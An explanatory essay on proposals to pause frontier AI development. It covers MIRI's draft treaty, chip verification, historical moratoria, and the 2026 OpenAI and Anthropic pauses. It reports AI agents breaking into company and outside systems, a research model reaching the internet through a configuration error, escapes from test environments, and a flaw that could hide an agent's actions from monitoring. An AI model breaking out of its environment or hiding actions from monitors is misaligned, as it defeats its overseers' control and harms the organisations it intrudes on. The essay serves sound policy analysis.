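*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States could perhaps manage without international cooperation if strict export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved a large enough lead. American export policy in 2026 was inconsistent, since the government relaxed controls on selling chips to China but tightened controls on renting them.

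Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would form the first governing council, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could own and use AI chips under supervision while non-members generally couldn't buy them. If a country pressed ahead anyway, members would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb its data centers.

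AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that enough countries would ever agree to a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argued that every government could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and then cheating. She thinks the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than poison gas. MIRI answers that a government gains nothing by being first to build something that kills its own citizens. That argument would persuade only governments that believed in the danger, and Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025.

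Two governments could also agree to slow AI development rather than halt it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for tools that would let both countries do this without relying on trust alone.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For AI, it starts with chips because, unlike algorithms, they are physical objects. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips as they leave and track them to registered data centers. China's growing chip industry would need separate monitoring.

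Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that preceded the H200, is too large and uses too much electricity to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For smaller sites, governments would have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers.

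The draft would require owners to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site within 120 days. At realistic speeds, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the main limit of 10^24.

Better algorithms or secretly linked clusters could weaken this protection. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after about two years the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24 model in roughly 73 days. Someone could also secretly link ten such clusters, for about $5 million in total, and reach 10^24 in the same 73 days if spreading the work lost no efficiency. The draft prohibits this, but inspectors would have to find ten small rooms instead of one large building.

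Inspectors at a registered site would then have to work out what the chips were doing. Electricity use and heat give some clues, but network traffic is a better one because, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could require slower cables between the chips, which would still let customers use an existing chatbot but would make large-scale training impractical. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample of the jobs themselves to check the results.

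People can report violations that inspectors miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them and keep track of where they worked. The treaty would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures should work best against large secret projects, where many people know enough to report a violation, but a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

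The draft's inspections of suspicious sites have a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, but the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Each government would still have its own spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious, but suspicion is a weak basis for deciding whether to abandon a treaty or bomb a data center.

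### What exists and what does not

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative coordinated a broader study of verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small data centers, algorithms would improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

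MIRI's team thinks an agreement could work immediately, and Aaron Scher contributed to both studies. The two positions are closer than they seem, because MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than learning what it's computing without seeing its owner's secrets. Governments could therefore start a strict halt now if they were willing to lose many existing AI services. After several years of work on verification, a halt would mean losing far fewer of them.

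Some of the technology already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), by the lead researcher of the Oxford study, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, so that each could trust the result without seeing the others' data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data during processing.

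Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China seriously tried to break it. For that case he proposes a stronger system, which nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. Each side's chips would produce a digital fingerprint of their work that revealed nothing about the contents. Later, the owner would bring the original data to a highly secure data center overseen by both countries. The fingerprint would show whether the data was genuine, and a program at the center would check whether the work had followed the rules.

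| Task | Position |
|---|---|
| Finding the largest data centers | Possible now |
| Tracking new chips from the main factories | Feasible now, but no international system exists |
| Confirming that registered chips are off | Possible with inspectors on site |
| Checking commercial AI work without exposing secrets | Demonstrated between cooperating organizations |
| Checking secret government work | Needs years of research and construction |
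| Controlling chips remotely, despite a state's attempts to cheat | Two to five years of development, by an estimate Scher and colleagues cite |
| Finding small hidden clusters | Difficult, with no reliable method |

### When it would end

A pause with a set end date is easy to explain and to check. The 2023 open letter, for example, asked for at least six months. But six months of research might not make the next model safe, and extending the pause would require the same political fight again.

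A government could instead pause until it had set up a regulator. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses this option and the worry that the regulator might approve almost nothing. Its example is American nuclear power, where it claims the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented both major accidents and new plants after 1975. In fact, dozens of American reactors opened after 1975, and one of them, at Three Mile Island, partly melted down in 1979. But the commission did become known for slow and expensive approvals, so the worry is reasonable.

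MIRI would make ending the halt depend on progress in safety. Its suggested conditions include several years of success in solving alignment problems (problems in making AI reliably do what people intend) and a consensus among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Any council member could block an amendment to the treaty, so China or the United States could prolong the halt even if every other country thought the conditions had been met.

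Matthew Barnett, a critic of pause proposals, considers a short pause much better than an indefinite one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became permanent bans. He fears that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length could lead to a permanent ban. A pause with a fixed end, which legislators could renew only by voting again, would reduce that risk and give companies a date to prepare for.

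### What the extra time would be worth

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, made an influential case for slowing AI development when many people worried about AI thought that was hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people who feared a dangerous machine often planned to build a safer one first. She thought they should also consider preventing anyone from building the dangerous one, at least while the danger remained unclear. Her colleagues were enthusiastic about tackling huge technical problems but dismissed huge political ones, and she saw no obvious reason to think slowing AI was harder than solving the technical problems.

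Slowing AI helps only if people use the time well, and Belrose argues that a pause would make safety research worse, because researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and she thinks most of their theoretical work from that period proved useless or misleading. She also argues that safety research is almost inseparable from research that makes AI more capable, so a government can't easily stop capabilities research while protecting safety work.

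Belrose's argument against a pause was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. Researchers now have models that work for days at a time and have broken into other organizations' computers, so they can study plenty of real misbehavior without building anything more powerful. Belrose could reply that nobody would have found these problems under a 2023 pause, and that the next generation may have new ones. The case for a pause is therefore stronger if the problems in today's models resemble those in later ones.

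A strict ban on modifying advanced models would stop some of the work that a pause is supposed to make time for. MIRI's draft would let researchers retrain existing models up to its limit and could exempt safety evaluations.

Delay also has drawbacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make superintelligence a serious subject with a 2014 book on its dangers, but he now argues that long delays could be a mistake for people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

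His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and ends aging. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building it immediately raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

That result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If success would give people 60 years instead, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%. The model also includes only two choices, building superintelligence now or never building it.

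When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually zero or a few years. It's longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is very fast, there's little need to wait, and if it's very slow, waiting achieves little.

A rough version of his model shows what a one-year pause would have to accomplish. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today:

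(1 − new risk) × 0.975 > 1 − 0.20, so new risk < 18%

On these assumptions, the pause is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than about two percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but a well-used year could plausibly achieve a reduction that small.

The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that other important factors would also affect which timeline is best overall. His paper is therefore a good argument against the view that delay does no harm, but it doesn't settle whether governments should pause.

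Delay would also do less harm under a narrow pause. Doctors could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialized medical AI. Patients would lose only the treatments that depended on more powerful general-purpose systems, though these might be the most valuable.

Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when to stop. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom would move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it so that researchers could study the actual system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Bostrom's timing makes sense only if developers can keep such a model contained while they study it. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are evidence against that assumption.

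### The jump afterwards

If chips keep improving during a pause, developers could use all the improvement at once when it ends. Belrose calls this a hardware overhang, and others call it a compute overhang. She thinks a sudden jump in AI ability would be especially dangerous because people would have little time to notice problems and fix them.

From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. On that trend, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause, but only about 1.7 times as much after a two-year pause. If algorithms could also be made three times as efficient in each year of a two-year pause, the same budget would achieve about 16 times as much by the end (9 × 1.7).

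A jump of that size would be worrying, but it would not take AI further than it would have gone without the pause. Developers would have made the same gains two years earlier and in smaller steps. The danger is the speed of the change, so the obvious remedy is to raise the limit gradually. If the regulator raised it no faster than AI had been advancing before the pause, developers would stay about two years behind their old path and avoid a sudden jump.

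Belrose doubts that governments would manage this. Companies would have a strong interest in ending the pause quickly, and voters might treat it as a partisan issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Governments could reduce the overhang beforehand by limiting chip production, as MIRI's treaty allows. But that would hurt buyers who want chips for permitted uses and add the chip industry to the pause's opponents.

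The overhang is a weaker objection to a short pause than to a long one, provided algorithms don't improve quickly during the pause. Longer pauses need controls on chips and research as well as training, which makes them harder to adopt and enforce.

### Hidden work and concentrated power

Belrose expects the researchers who care least about safety to be the most willing to evade a pause. They could take jobs in countries without one, or stay in their own country and train models remotely on foreign chips. Governments that hadn't joined the pause would welcome them. Even if fewer people worked on frontier AI, the ones who continued might be more reckless than those who stopped.

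This is a strong objection to a one-country pause, but it is weaker against a broad treaty. Anyone who wanted to continue would also have to find enough chips, and a project that has to stay small and secret can't easily hire, publish or borrow money. So far, frontier AI has needed large companies that can do these things. A treaty would become less effective if better algorithms let small projects build frontier AI.

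Enforcement strong enough to stop secret work could be dangerous. Belrose and Barnett worry that a global authority able to enforce an indefinite pause could become a permanent tyranny. MIRI's draft treaty would give two governments a veto over the most advanced AI work in every member country. A country that left would risk attack unless it surrendered or destroyed its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

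Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, but they consider the current course worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. They would limit the treaty's powers to AI, require public explanations for attacks, and have the council review each attack. These safeguards would restrain small countries more than they would the United States or China, since either of those two could veto a decision against itself.

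People who think superintelligence is far off, or easy to control, should see the concentration of power under MIRI's treaty as a greater threat than superintelligence. Those who expect companies to build it within a few years have more reason to accept the treaty. A temporary national pause would need fewer new powers than the treaty because the government could rely on ordinary courts and inspectors, but foreign developers could continue.

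### Earlier halts

Campaigners often cite earlier cases in which scientists or governments stopped dangerous work. The halts differed greatly in what they covered.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments, voluntarily | About seven months | Most other genetic research |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | New federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | About three years | Work with other funding, work abroad and some exempted projects |
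| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Still in force | Underground tests, and tests by countries that didn't sign |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging example for people who want a short pause. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone experiments that might create dangerous microbes. The following February, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that researchers will sometimes accept limits on their own work.

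The biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Their field was small, no large industry depended on the experiments, and they could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent safety measure for superintelligence, so a seven-month AI pause might end with no agreed rules to replace it.

The gain-of-function pause shows that one government can halt some research for years while it writes new rules. It did so by withholding federal grants, which many virus laboratories depend on. The largest AI developers rely on investors and customers, so Congress would have to prohibit their work rather than stop paying for it. The pause also did not stop similar experiments in other countries.

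The test ban has lasted longest and is the only one of the three that bound rival powers. Its negotiators left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. An earlier halt, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958, covered all tests but had no inspections. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in 1961 and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

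The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop the development of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. A treaty that limited only large training runs could have a similar result. Inspectors would probably catch anyone who openly built a huge model, while researchers kept finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller ones.

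## Pauses that companies have made themselves

An AI company can stop its own work without anyone else's agreement, whereas the 1963 test ban required rival governments to agree first. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. Their halts are the closest thing yet to a trial of an AI pause, although each covered only part of one company's work.

### What stopped, and when it restarted

| Work affected | When it stopped | Trigger the company gave | End |
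|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Summer, announced 18 August | Its agents' break-in at another company in July | After two weeks, but 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI: training, testing and some internal use of its most capable models | About 20 September | A research model reached the internet | 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | No date given |
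| Anthropic: training of its next frontier model | November | None, described as a precaution | Planned for January |
| Anthropic: general release of some advanced models | Announced 30 November | Safeguards below its own standard | When they meet the standard |

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI later said the pause "did not halt all research". When it announced the pause in August, it was still holding back its largest run and many jobs involving its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing Astra in early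 September, so the pause delayed that model by weeks at most.

The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it strengthened its defenses and set teams of AI agents to try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

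Nora Belrose has argued that safety researchers would learn little during a pause. In those 11 days, OpenAI's agents found real weaknesses without a more powerful model to study, including a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. But this was security work, so it gives little evidence about whether researchers could use a pause to make future models want what people want, which is the harder problem and the one Belrose had in mind.

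OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The decision kept the model from customers but didn't necessarily stop any training.

Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and that he would extend the delay if the company's safety work wasn't good enough by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. The delay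 is much less than a halt to frontier development. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and three weeks before the announcement the company had introduced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### What six weeks is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. Six weeks is 42 days and four months is about 122, so a six-week delay is worth about a third of a doubling:

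2^(42 ÷ 122) ≈ 1.27

If the delay set Anthropic's whole program back by six weeks, a model that would otherwise have managed ten-hour tasks on a given date would manage tasks of about eight hours. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 11-day delay would reduce ten hours to about 9.4.

Because other work continued, 1.27 is an upper bound for a delay of exactly six weeks. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and retraining existing models, and can use the idle chips for experiments. Whatever they discover before January will go into the delayed model, which may then be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The figure could be higher if moving so many people to safety work slowed everything else, but Anthropic hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check. The effect on the world's best AI is even smaller, because Anthropic's rivals didn't stop.

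Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. If every American company waited six weeks and no Chinese company did, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The delay is a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic, but six weeks is very little time to solve problems that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI think could take decades.

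### Why the companies stopped

Incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses. Each began soon after its agents got into systems they shouldn't have, and during each pause OpenAI fixed the kind of weakness they had used. OpenAI attributes the summer pause to the July break-in, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also links the two. But almost any company would stop to fix its systems after its own software had broken into them, so these pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop over a danger that hadn't yet caused damage.

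OpenAI's caution over Astra is better evidence of that. On 7 August the company slowed Astra's development because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack, and said that Astra had played no part in the July incident. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), which counts against the idea that officials ordered the delay. The threat of government action may still have influenced OpenAI, since in June the administration had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market almost overnight.

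Legal exposure is harder to assess. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. A company facing possible lawsuits has reason to show that it acted quickly, but little reason to say that lawyers influenced the decision.

Employees' role is clearest in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but the researchers might have raised their concerns without it, since objecting to a model's test results is part of a safety researcher's job.

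Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's delay. Public alarm and the November elections may have made the delay easier to justify. Amodei spoke to Burnham on 28 November, but the call probably came too late to affect the decision, because training had been due to start that month.

Anthropic also had a business reason. Its weights and training methods are among its most valuable property, so protecting them from theft serves shareholders as well as the public. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion.

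Shareholders may be less patient with a longer halt. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of that. The company will have to pay for that infrastructure whether or not it's allowed, or willing, to train on it. A six-week pause may be tolerable, particularly while existing models bring in money, but a pause of several years could ruin the company.

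### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. *Axios* reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026 and that, under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, in a race that Amodei described as close. The company could still slow down without the promise, but outsiders had lost a standard they could hold it to. Anthropic chose the length of its November delay, will itself decide whether its progress is sufficient, and could have started training on schedule without breaking any promise.

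Amodei still writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That leaves the judgment to people who have staked their company on the belief that it can. The AI writer thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognize the danger in time.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. Anthropic's old pledge might therefore never have been enforceable, even if the company had kept it in place.

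### Amodei's plan for legislation

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development if necessary. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked companies to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Sam Altman endorsed the idea within days but insisted that "pacing" didn't mean "stopping".

The second part of Amodei's essay, published with the news of the delay, is addressed more to Congress. It has five principles:

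- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A newly trained model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more powerful one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
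- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version that exempts safety research. If AI systems could build their successors in a few days, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 rounds of improvement a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. The wait would give people some time to study each model before it changed the next one, but it would not limit the size of the improvement in each round.

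These proposals go well beyond what Anthropic wanted in 2024, when it objected to letting California sue over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Now its chief executive wants regulators to be able to block a training run. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. His position is closer to Lori Trahan's November outline than to the single national rule that some technology companies have asked for.

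Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. The objection about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause by the United States alone. thezvi notes that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included China.

### OpenAI's missing limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September for voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards. On 22 November he suggested that companies agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on "perplexity", until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

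Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a logarithm of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be.

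Perplexity changes more steadily than scores on particular tests, which soon become too easy. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a much more powerful system. The companies also test on different data, and *Exame* notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. To apply a common limit, companies would need a shared test, and someone would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

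Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future.

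The essay doesn't say what the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any consequence for a company that breaks the rules. In September OpenAI had wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop, which would at least provide an enforcer. But no company has to change its plans until someone sets a specific limit.

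### Critics, competitors and antitrust law

Some critics suspect that a company calling for a slowdown wants to protect its own position. In June, the blogger manton wrote in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would be convenient for a company already bringing in billions of dollars. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules only large companies can afford would let those companies "close the club", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) puts it. He also asks who would control the officials with power over a kill switch.

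Self-interest probably explains some of Amodei's plan, but not all of it. Under the plan, Anthropic would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now before using a new model for frontier research, and a regulator could veto its training runs. A company looking only for protection from startups could have asked for much less. Le Pogam's concern about officials is harder to dismiss. Requiring the government to prove its case to a judge, as the Cato Institute suggests, would partly address it.

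Other critics think the plan is too weak. Casar replied to Amodei that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better" and renewed his call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports independent audits but expects that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little. He adds that evaluators inside the companies haven't received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

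A recent review of OpenAI's systems partly supports his doubts. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in a pilot earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

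The companies answer that pausing alone lets their rivals gain on them. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Freedom Bunker*. Nobody has shown how many customers or how much of its lead OpenAI lost in 11 days, but the argument gets stronger as a pause gets longer. It also supports binding rules, since a company that fears being overtaken should want a law that makes its rivals stop too.

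A private agreement could be illegal, because American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products or limit output, even when they have a good motive. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* describes a September post in which Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He was talking about steps each company can take by itself, such as independent audits and writing a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before the run begins. A joint promise not to build anything above a certain level is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Altman has since suggested discussing perplexity as part of the companies' work under the White House Accord, but a voluntary accord can't exempt them from a statute. If Congress set the limit itself, the companies wouldn't need to make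 a deal with one another.

Britain is trying to get governments to agree instead. Burnham wants the G20 to sign his "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The compact is based on human control, transparency, independent checks on development, and wider benefits from AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The compact has no settled form, and it would need support from the United States and China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, the Associated Press reports.

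enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarizing a Politico report, says Burnham will probably avoid any major move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December and start private talks instead. Pachocki thinks AI could begin producing fundamental advances in its own training as early as 2027, possibly before the leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit.
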